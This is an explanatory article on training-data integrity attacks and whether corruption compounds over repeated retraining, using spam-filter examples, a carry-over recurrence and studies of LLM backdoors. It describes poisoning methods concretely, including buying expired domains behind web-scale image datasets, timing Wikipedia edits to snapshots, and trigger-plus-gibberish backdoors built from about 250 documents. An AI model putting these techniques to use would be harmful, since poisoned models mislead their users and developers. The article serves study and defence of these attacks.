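# Training-data integrity attacks and how small corruptions grow over repeated retraining

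## Training data, retraining and integrity attacks

A training-data integrity attack is an attempt to make a machine learning system give wrong outputs by tampering with the examples it learns from, while the system otherwise seems to work. Such attacks are studied in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with how learning systems behave when someone is trying to defeat them. The field developed in computer security, around spam filters and intrusion detectors, and now also covers image classifiers and large language models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known training-data attack of any kind to 2006. That attack had a blunter aim than an integrity attack, to make software that generated computer worm signatures unusable.

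Operators retrain many such systems every week or every month on fresh data, and an attacker who can reach that data gets a new opportunity each time. Retraining also raises the question of whether a small corruption planted early fades as clean data arrives, stays as it is, or compounds.

### How a model learns, and why it has to learn again

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training is the search for values of those numbers that fit a set of examples, and the examples are the training data. Take a mail provider whose users can mark any message as spam or as legitimate. Every weekend the provider gathers the marked messages and trains its filter on them. Each example is a pair: the message, x, and the mark, y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. In the usual formulation, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security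 of machine learning*, set out for security systems, training picks the function f that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ·C(f)

The loss ℓ penalises each example on which f(x) disagrees with y. The sum runs over all the examples, and nothing in the expression distinguishes planted examples from legitimate ones. C(f) measures how complicated the function is, and weighting it by λ discourages functions so complicated that they merely memorise the data.

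One example is SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter on which researchers have tested many attacks. It scores each word by estimating the probability that a message containing it is spam. It then combines the scores of the words in a message and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of messages marked as spam and as legitimate, and the word "refinance" occurs in 90 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its score is about 0.9. If an attacker adds 90 more messages that contain the word and are marked as legitimate, the score drops to roughly 0.47, and the word no longer counts against a message.

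Training of this sort works only if the data the model learns from and the data it later makes decisions about come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption. It rarely holds for long outside the laboratory. Spammers change their wording and their products, network traffic shifts as services come and go, and people coin words and write about events that no older text contains. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators of industrial control systems often retrain their attack detectors because the plant's signals change over time. Developers therefore follow a retraining cycle in which they collect data, update the model, deploy it and start again. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that retraining can itself be a defence, since an attacker who has studied last month's detector then has to study a new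 one. They also regard retraining as the least understood part of learning in hostile surroundings.

### Four ways to retrain

Barreno and colleagues allow for retraining on "some or all" of the accumulated data, and a good deal hangs on that choice.

The mail provider may keep every marked message and train a fresh filter on the whole archive each weekend. Suppose 100,000 marked messages arrive a week, the archive already holds 99 clean weeks, and an attacker supplies 1,000 of the messages in week 100. The attacker's share of the incoming data (written ν) is 1% that week, but only 0.01% of what the filter trains on. If the attacker keeps up the same pace for another 98 weeks, that 0.01% rises to 0.5%. Legitimate changes in the mail are diluted in the same way, and Huang and colleagues point out that a model which never discards anything becomes steadily less able to adapt. Dilution also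 protects some words less than others. In SpamBayes, common words have stable scores because they appear in so many messages, but a few messages can change the score of a rare word. If only the attacker's messages mention a newly invented product, the ten million old messages do not offset their effect on the score of its name.

A sliding window keeps only recent data, such as the last four weeks. The same one-off batch of 1,000 messages now makes up 0.25% of the training set, twenty-five times its share of the archive, but it drops out after four weeks. If the attack continues, its share reaches the full 1% within a month.

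The provider can also continue training last week's filter on this week's messages instead of starting over. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes training from scratch, which starts from random parameters, from fine-tuning, which starts from a model that somebody has already trained. When training continues from an existing filter, the provider doesn't need to keep the old messages, because their effect remains in the parameters. Deleting a poisoned message from storage therefore doesn't change a filter that has already learned from it, and the provider would have to return to an earlier copy of the filter or retrain from scratch.

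In the fourth arrangement, an earlier model produces or selects the training data. Language models now learn partly from text that other models wrote (synthetic data), and developers often use a model to choose which documents or outputs enter the next training set (curation). The mail filter also influences its own training data, though nobody planned it, because users mark the messages they see and the filter determines which ones those are. Users mark spam that reaches the inbox, but, as Huang and colleagues observe, most are less likely to notice a legitimate message wrongly sent to the spam folder. The error then goes uncorrected in the next cycle because nobody has marked the message.

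Real systems mix these arrangements. The network detector that Huang and colleagues studied used a one-week training window. Each week it was retrained on the previous week's traffic, minus anything the previous detector had flagged as anomalous, so each detector's flags helped determine the next one's training data.

### Kinds of attack

Poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing training data to change what a model learns. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, introduced the scheme that most researchers use to place poisoning among other attacks, and the 2010 paper develops it along three axes. The first is influence. A "causative" (training-time) attack works on the training data, while an "exploratory" (use-time) attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the finished model already makes. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity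 attack gets hostile input accepted as harmless, while an availability attack gets so much harmless input rejected that the system denies service to its own users. The third is specificity, which ranges from a targeted attack on one particular message to an indiscriminate attack, for which any error in a broad class will do.

Huang and colleagues added privacy to the second axis, for attacks that extract confidential information from the model, which makes twelve combinations. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack that violated privacy, but Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoning helps an attacker infer properties of the rest of the training data.

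NIST's 2025 terms largely follow this scheme, with wider definitions.

| Distinction | Barreno and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|
| When the attack happens | Causative or exploratory | Training-time or deployment-time |
| Integrity | Hostile input passes as benign | The system misperforms and gives the predictions the attacker wants |
| Availability | Benign input blocked (2010); so many errors of either kind that the system is useless (2011) | Other users lose timely and reliable access |
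| Privacy | Secrets of the system's users leak (added 2011) | Restricted information leaks about the training data or the model |
| Breadth | Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate axis; part of the names of attacks |

The wider definition of integrity suits systems that have no "hostile" class to let through, such as chatbots, but it also reclassifies some attacks. Suppose a merchant poisons a filter so that it blocks one expected message from a competitor. Barreno and colleagues would call this a targeted availability attack because a legitimate message is lost. Under the NIST scheme it looks like an integrity violation, because the filter makes the one prediction the merchant wanted and otherwise works normally. The NIST document also classes as an availability attack one that makes industrial detectors miss real attacks, although by its own definitions this seems closer to an integrity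 violation. For slow corruption, the most useful test is that of Cinà and colleagues, who count an attack as an integrity attack if it lets malicious activity past the system without disturbing normal operation.

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which an attacker changes the model's parameters directly. From here on, "poisoning" means data poisoning.

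### What poisoning is not

Evasion is an attack on a model in use. A spammer, for example, misspells words typical of spam or pads the message with innocent ones, while the filter itself stays unchanged. In principle, the damage ends with that message. In a system that retrains, however, a spam message that gets through and is stored as legitimate mail becomes a wrong training example, so the distinction between use-time and training-time attacks is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Backdoors also involve both stages. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later include it in the message that is to get through. Vassilev and colleagues identify this as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the input.

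Honest errors are harder to separate from poisoning, since a careless user and a malicious one may press the same button. But an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt, and Cinà and colleagues report that flipping labels at random can do much less harm than flipping well-chosen ones. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that sets a limit for the worst case. If the defender will tolerate an error rate of r, an attacker who completely controls a share ν of the examples can in general prevent the learner from reaching that rate once ν ≥ r/(1 + r). For a tolerated error of 1%, a share of just under 1% is enough. The result holds within one formal model of learning, which does not fit every system.

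Honest messages can harm a filter's training just as poisoned ones do, so the data alone may not reveal who meant harm. Barreno and colleagues tested a screening rule that discards any message whose addition to the training set makes a filter noticeably less accurate. On mail that contained no attack, the rule discarded about 3% of the messages. The filter trained on the rest caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, but recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%.

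An attacker can also steal a deployed model by sending it queries and reconstructing its design or parameters from the answers, which NIST calls model extraction. Extraction does not change the victim model's decisions. It matters here mainly as preparation for poisoning, because an attacker with a working copy can take their time designing poisoned data for it.

### Adding to the data and editing it

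An attacker who can write to the provider's storage can flip the labels on last year's mail or delete messages that contradict a planned campaign. The archive then offers no protection, because old data is as exposed as new data. Most attackers lack this access. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a widely used type of classifier, describes a more realistic case in which the attacker cannot access the existing database but can supply new data to it. Companies that collect malware from public repositories, or from decoy machines set up to attract it, accept samples from their adversaries every day.

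The two attackers call for different precautions. Checksums and access controls reveal or prevent changes to stored messages, but they don't catch a poisoned message submitted through the normal channel, because nobody has altered it since. An attacker who can only add messages must also outweigh the honest data, which an attacker with edit access may be able to remove.

Huang and colleagues also distinguish attackers by how much they can change each example. A spammer can write whatever he likes in his messages but can insert only a limited number of them. Someone who attacks a traffic monitor cannot insert examples, because each example is the total traffic in one slice of time, but he can shift many examples by a limited amount by sending extra traffic. He changes the data as it is being recorded, without altering the stored copy.

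An attacker may also be limited by a lack of control over the labels. If people or other software assign them, the attacker has to use "clean-label" poisoning, which relies on misleading examples with correct labels. If the attacker controls the labels, flipping them may be enough.

### The mail filter under attack

The easiest way for an attacker to influence the mail provider's weekly retraining is to send mail. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to advertise watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that contain the same words in a different order. The two versions are identical to a filter that only counts words. If users mark the harmless messages as legitimate and the weekend's retraining includes them, Monday's campaign gets through. This targeted integrity attack fails if the campaign starts before the retraining,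 and it works poorly for words such as "Viagra" that already appear in a great deal of past spam.

The second way to corrupt the training data is through users' marking of mail as spam or legitimate, and much depends on who the users are. Huang and colleagues thought it far-fetched that someone would deliberately sabotage their own personal filter. They also thought it easier to trick such a person into marking odd-looking legitimate mail as spam than into marking spam as legitimate, which favours availability attacks over integrity attacks. On public webmail, however, an attacker can open accounts, send spam to himself and mark it as legitimate. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, simulated the result with a "pseudospam" attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker's messages enter training as legitimate mail, and measured how many of the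 attacker's messages the filter then let through.

Attackers can use the same entry points for the other aims. To make the filter unusable, an attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. Users mark them as spam, the filter comes to associate every ordinary word with spam, and it blocks legitimate mail until people switch it off. To create a backdoor, the attacker sends spam containing an unusual string of characters, has his own accounts mark it as legitimate, and adds the string to later messages that he wants the filter to let through. An attacker seeking private information can test how the filter treats particular words without changing the training data, which may reveal what its users typically write about.

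Attackers have tried this on real systems. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, less than a day after releasing it. Vassilev and colleagues describe several campaigns around the same time in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam classifier and get other malicious mail past it. On VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies malware, someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. In each case, the attackers acted after the first model's release and relied on later updates.

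Anyone who read Tay's posts could see that it had been corrupted. Ruining a spam filter is nearly as conspicuous, because availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues note. But a filter that misses only one family of watch advertisements has almost the same accuracy as it did the week before. The provider therefore has no reason to pause retraining, and next weekend's training set includes whatever marks users put on the mail that this filter delivered.

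## What it means for a corruption to compound

Corruption compounds if the corruption already in a system produces more, with no further help from the attacker. For example, if few users mark the spam that a poisoned filter delivers, and the provider treats unmarked messages as legitimate, this week's mistake helps cause next week's. Unpaid debt grows similarly. Someone who owes £100 at 20% a month and pays nothing owes £120 after one month and £144 after two, because the lender also charges interest on the first month's interest.

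Descriptions of growing error often don't specify whether the errors add or multiply. Scientific American describes an experiment in which each new language model learns from the previous one's output, and reports that "errors build atop one another" until the tenth model answers a question about English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits. That wording fits either kind of growth. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that each stage of a training pipeline amplifies contamination from earlier stages. But he describes a single pass from data collection to finished model, and he gives no rate of amplification.

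### Carry-over and fresh injection

Let e(t) be the corruption at retraining cycle t. For the mail filter, it can be the percentage of incoming spam that the filter delivers but that a filter trained on clean data would have caught. The simplest rule that separates old corruption from new is

e(t+1) = ρ·e(t) + d

The carry-over factor ρ is the number by which one cycle multiplies the corruption already present. The fresh injection d is what the attacker newly adds in that cycle. Applying the rule t times gives

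e(t) = ρᵗ·e(0) + d·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹)

Each cycle multiplies the attacker's earlier additions by ρ, so older additions have been multiplied more times than recent ones. The sum in brackets accounts for this and equals (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ), or t when ρ = 1.

The table applies this to a filter that starts with a corruption of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrations and describe no real system.

| Regime | ρ | d | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | After 30 cycles |
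|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 1.2 | 0 | 0.62% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Accumulation | 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Saturation | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.46% | just under 0.5% | just under 0.5% |

With ρ = 1.2, the corruption doubles about every 3.8 cycles, even though the attacker adds nothing after the first batch. With ρ = 1, old corruption stays constant, and the total rises only because the attacker adds another 0.1 points each cycle. With ρ = 0.8, each cycle removes a fifth of the existing corruption, so the amount removed grows with the total until it equals the amount the attacker injects. The total then levels off at d/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5%.

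For the first fifteen cycles, accumulation produces more corruption than compounding, so fast early growth isn't evidence of compounding. What happens after the attacker stops is more informative. If he stops after ten cycles, the corruption with ρ = 0.8 falls from 0.46% to about 0.05% over the next ten. With ρ = 1, it stays at 1.1%. With ρ = 1.2, he had already stopped, and the corruption still rises.

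Values of ρ close to 1 are hard to tell apart in early cycles. If corruption starts at 0.1% and another 0.1% is injected each cycle, it reaches 1.05% after ten cycles for ρ = 0.99, 1.10% for ρ = 1 and 1.16% for ρ = 1.01. Ordinary noise in a filter's error rate could easily hide these differences. After a hundred cycles, the figures are 6.4%, 10.1% and 17.3%. Corruption can also level off at a high value. With ρ = 0.99, it eventually approaches 10%, a hundred times the starting level.

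### Where the carry-over factor comes from

The best-developed theory of such loops concerns predictions that influence the outcomes being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Data from that loan then seems to confirm the bank's judgement.

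They also give a small example in which the recurrence appears exactly. A model predicts a coin toss from a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where θ is the deployed model's single parameter, μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the model's own influence on the coin. A model retrained on these tosses learns the total effect, so

θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

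Here ε replaces ρ and μ replaces d. Repeated retraining brings θ to μ/(1 − ε), which Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point because retraining there returns the same model. Their example has no attacker, but if someone pushed θ up by 0.05 once, with ε at 0.3, 0.015 of the push would remain after one retraining and 0.0045 after two. Compounding is impossible in this example because ε must stay below one half for the probabilities to be valid.

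For a wider class of models, Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove that one retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most

(1 − α)·εβ/γ

In this expression, ε measures how far the data moves when the model's parameters move, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the parameters. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave their best values, and α is the share of the data that the deployed model doesn't influence. If εβ/γ is 1.5, the factor is 1.5 when α is 0, 1.2 when α is 0.2, and 0.75 when α is 0.5.

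This factor is an upper limit on ρ, so a value of 1.2 allows growth without guaranteeing it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise concludes only that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge when the conditions fail. The distance is also measured from the stable point, which may differ from the model that clean data would have produced. α covers any data the model doesn't influence, poisoned or not. An attacker who sends the same poisoned mail every week, whatever the filter does, therefore contributes to α. His messages dilute the feedback as other people's do, but they also move the stable point in the direction he wants, and the recurrence includes that movement in d.

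A model can also label its own future training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses a dataset collected from the internet that grows each round by m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. The next model trains on all the data so far. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the bias of the model's predictions stays within δ(m + k)/m of the original human bias, however many rounds follow.

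Taori and Hashimoto's limit has the form d/(1 − ρ), where the injection d is δ and the carry-over factor ρ is k/(m + k), the model's share of the new labels. As long as people supply some of the labels, ρ is below 1 and the bias levels off. The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. When Taori and Hashimoto ran such loops, gender bias in image labels and toxicity in generated text increased over the rounds, although nobody was attacking the data. What they call "amplification" can therefore occur with ρ below 1.

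### Where the comparison with debt fails

Clean messages dilute corruption in proportion to how much there is, so they lower ρ itself. By contrast, a fixed repayment of £10 a month matters less and less as a debt grows. Clean data lowers ρ only for errors it has some bearing on, so a single filter can have a ρ of 0.5 for the score of a common word and almost 1 for the score of a word only the attacker uses.

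The clean data does not always have to be new. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) examines models that train on a mixture of real data and their own output. If the first model is good enough and real data makes up enough of every training set, retraining is stable even when the same real data is reused each time.

Unlike a debt, an error rate can't grow past 100%. With ρ = 1.2, the recurrence gives 85% after 37 cycles and 102% after 38, so it must have stopped describing the filter before then. Some errors reach their maximum immediately. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset containing photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, two-thirds of which are labelled as nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses, so its bias can't get any worse. If people and the model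 then label equal numbers of new photographs, the share labelled as nurses in the dataset rises towards five-sixths and levels off. A model that assigned labels at random in the proportions of its training data would keep the share at two-thirds.

The factor ρ can change as the corruption grows. Users may overlook one odd advertisement a month but start marking them when twenty arrive in a day, which lowers ρ. If they give up on the filter and stop marking anything, ρ rises. A value measured while the corruption is small is therefore a poor guide to what happens once it is large. Similarly, the guarantee in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* applies only near a particular stable model, so it doesn't cover an attacker who pushes the system far from it.

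Harm may also rise suddenly while the corruption grows steadily. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.9, a watch advertisement scores 0.97, and poisoning lowers that score by 0.02 a week. The filter still blocks the advertisement for three weeks, but in the fourth the score reaches 0.89 and every copy gets through. The corruption of the score grew linearly, but a count of delivered advertisements would show a sudden jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that decision-makers commonly act on thresholds like this one. The data can then change abruptly after a tiny change in the model, and retraining may have no stable point. The lack of a stable point need not mean runaway growth. The filter might deliver the advertisement one week, learn from the complaints and block it the next, then deliver it again because there were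 no new complaints to learn from.

### Growth that the attacker supplies, and pushes that last

Corruption can also rise solely because the attacker sends more poisoned mail each week. If a provider trains every filter from scratch on a single week of mail, with no influence from earlier filters, ρ is 0. Suppose an attacker first sends this provider enough poisoned mail to cause a corruption of 0.1%, then increases the amount by 20% a week. If the corruption is proportional to the amount, it reaches 0.62% after ten weeks, the same as with ρ = 1.2 and a single batch. But by then he has to send more than six times as much poisoned mail as at the start, and if he sends none for a week, the corruption disappears at the next retraining.

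When both kinds of growth are present, the total eventually grows at the faster rate. With ρ = 0.8 and an injection that increases by 20% a week, the total eventually grows by 20% a week, even though the system removes a fifth of its old corruption at each retraining. Determining whether a system compounds corruption therefore requires knowing how much the attacker put in. The published bounds on detectors that summarise normal traffic by its average, or centroid, mostly concern that amount.

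Lock-in differs from compounding in that an early push persists without growing. For example, if each ball drawn from an urn goes back with another of the same colour, the first few draws have a lasting effect on the mixture. In the recurrence, the simplest form of lock-in is ρ = 1 with d = 0. A mail filter that wrongly sends a small shop's newsletters to an unread spam folder may keep doing so for years without affecting any other sender.

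A bad result can last without lock-in, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a loop with a single stable point, at which the model does as badly as possible on the data its own deployment produces. This can happen under conditions that guarantee retraining converges. The operator would end up with the worst available model whether the start was clean or poisoned, so an early attack would make no lasting difference. The system would still perform far worse than the best available model, but its corruption, measured against the model that clean data would have produced, would fade to nothing.

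### From small compromises to large failures

The claim that a small early compromise grows into a large failure has four premises:

1. A small corruption can enter the training data and have an effect.
2. The effect survives retraining.
3. The affected model worsens its next training data by more than clean data corrects.
4. No check removes the corruption in time.

All four conditions have to be true of the same corruption in the same system. Evidence that image datasets are easy to poison and separate evidence that a chatbot's errors persist don't together show that corruption compounds in either case.

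The best-supported premise is that attackers can get corrupted data into a training set and change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that large models withstand a lot of random noise in their data, but that tiny amounts of deliberately chosen noise are enough to cause targeted mistakes. It also describes two ways to poison real datasets. Attackers can change an online image after a curator checks it but before someone downloads it for training, or they can edit pages in time for a snapshot of a site such as Wikipedia. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that changing a single data point can sometimes be enough. These are claims about what is possible, so one failed attack doesn't refute them. For a given system, the premise fails if attackers with realistic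 access and a realistic share of the data cannot make a poisoned model behave differently from a clean one.

Whether the effect survives depends heavily on how the operator retrains. It has not survived if, after the attack stops and the operator retrains as usual, the model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the poisoned data. Retraining on a sliding window may achieve this within weeks, unless the old model has influenced the newer data. Lohn notes that freezing a model and cutting it off from new information prevents further poisoning. In terms of the recurrence, freezing holds the corruption constant rather than removing it, and the frozen model can't adapt to new evasion attacks.

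The argument is about compounding because it assumes that the data worsens, which amounts to ρ > 1. A direct test of this premise needs two copies of the system. One copy receives a single poisoned batch and the other receives clean data, and each then retrains on whatever data its own decisions produce. The difference between them in one cycle, divided by the difference in the cycle before, is an estimate of ρ. If the ratio stays at or below 1, the premise is false for that system, at least for corruptions of the size tested. Showing that the poisoned copy remains worse is not enough to confirm the premise, because the copy would also remain worse for quite some time at a ratio of 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge when their conditions are broken, which makes growth possible, but ρ in a working system has to be measured.

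Without that premise, the other three can still lead to a serious failure if the attacker keeps injecting corrupted data. At a ρ of 0.99, the corruption eventually builds up to a hundred times the amount injected each week. This differs from a small early compromise that grows by itself, and the provider can stop the buildup by blocking further injections. If ρ is above 1, the provider must also remove the corruption already present.

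The last premise depends partly on time. At ρ = 1.2, a corruption of 0.1% needs thirteen cycles to pass 1%. That takes about three months with weekly retraining and more than a year with monthly retraining. Suppose the provider audits its filter every ten cycles and can detect any corruption above 1%. It would miss the corruption at the first audit, at 0.62%, and find it at the second, at 3.8%. Compounding works against the attacker here, because the corruption becomes easier to detect as it grows.

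That advantage disappears if the audit measures the wrong thing. Hershkovitz describes poisoned models that keep their accuracy on clean test data and also get past anomaly detectors and compliance audits. If the watch advertisements that a filter misses make up 0.05% of all spam, an audit of its overall catch rate with a 1% tolerance will not detect the problem, however many cycles it has.

A check can also prevent harm without fixing the corrupted model. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision model misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, but which brakes anyway because its laser or radar has detected crossing traffic. If the manufacturer records the braking as a correction, the next model may learn to read the sign. If it stores the image with the vision model's label, the mistake goes into the next training set.

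## How much a small corruption does and how long it lasts

A corruption can compound only if it enters the training data, changes what the model does and survives the next round of training. Researchers have tested these steps mainly on image and language models, usually within a single training run. Most of their experiments plant a backdoor, so the natural measure of corruption is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wants, minus the same percentage for a clean model. The poisoned model doesn't influence its own later training data in any of these experiments, so they can show how strong a corruption is at first and how quickly it fades, but not whether it causes further corruption.

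### Buying a place in the training data

Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, and the images can change after the list is published. People lease domain names, so when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the domain and serve a different image from the old address.

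*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that in 2023, about $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million captioned images each. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

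To test whether a small number of corrupted images can change a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. Someone who owns only the domain hosting an image can't edit its caption, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers intended. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

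Wikipedia is open to a different attack, which depends on timing. Its operators ask developers to use periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. A snapshot of the English edition starts on the 1st and the 20th of each month and copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but about a third of reversions come more than an hour after the edit. An edit made shortly before the copy therefore has a fair chance of getting into the snapshot. Using public edit histories, and without making any edits, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They expected blocks and limits on editing to keep attackers well below those totals.

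The two attacks differ in how long they corrupt the data used for retraining. The new owner of an expired domain poisons every later download for as long as they renew the registration, so each retraining on a new download takes in poisoned data again. A malicious Wikipedia edit enters one snapshot, and if an editor then undoes it, the next snapshot is clean and the edit stays in the training data only if developers keep using the old one.

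The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose. They found one domain in an older dataset of 3.3 million images that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but it belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader reject changed images.

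### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text at random, and ran every combination three times.

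Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. If the backdoor works, the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training.

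The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training text is more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack works about equally well. A larger share can even be less effective. In the smallest model's training text, 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0014% and the attack failed, while a ninth of that share was enough for the largest model.

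Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked.

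Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Also, 260 billion tokens of clean text without the trigger phrase give a model almost no evidence about what should follow that phrase.

Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor by themselves but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. Suppose a spam filter trains on fifty advertisements that all contain an odd string of characters and are all labelled "legitimate". It could learn that the string makes a message legitimate, or that advertisements in general are legitimate. If the training data also includes similar advertisements without the string, labelled "spam", only the first rule fits.

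The figure of 250 documents may not hold in other settings. Writing gibberish after a trigger is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more examples. Their largest model is small by commercial standards. They also put the documents straight into the training text, whereas a developer's quality filter might have removed pages ending in random characters.

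If the result extends to retrained models, a growing archive protects less than the falling share of poisoned documents suggests. Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch every year on everything it has collected, and 250 poisoned documents got in during the first year. Ten years later, their share may be a tenth of what it was, but each new model is still trained on all 250 and may learn the backdoor again. If each one does, the corruption is in lock-in, with a carry-over factor of about 1 and no fresh injection.

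Small contributions to such an archive could also add up unnoticed. An attacker who plants 100 documents a year would have too few to create a backdoor in the first year, but 300 by the third. The backdoor might then appear abruptly in the third model, even though the number of poisoned documents had grown steadily.

### What later training removes

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of web text that nobody has read in full. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, using a much smaller set of examples that people have often checked. An attacker can tamper with the web text far more easily than with the checked examples, so post-training is a realistic test of whether clean data removes the effects of earlier poisoning.

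Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran this test on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a pre-training set of 100 billion tokens, then post-trained the models on clean conversations. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They tested each of four kinds of poison in a separate set of models.

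| What the poison taught | Trigger | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | Survived; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favour one product over another, or assert a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent tilt towards the attacker's choice |
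| Comply with dangerous requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

The gibberish attack survived even when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens. They argue that an attacker could reach the 0.1% they used for the other three attacks. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their source dataset, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would corrupt up to 0.27% of the dataset, if the site's editors allowed edits on that scale. The researchers also expect that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish but would probably miss poisoned product comparisons in plain English.

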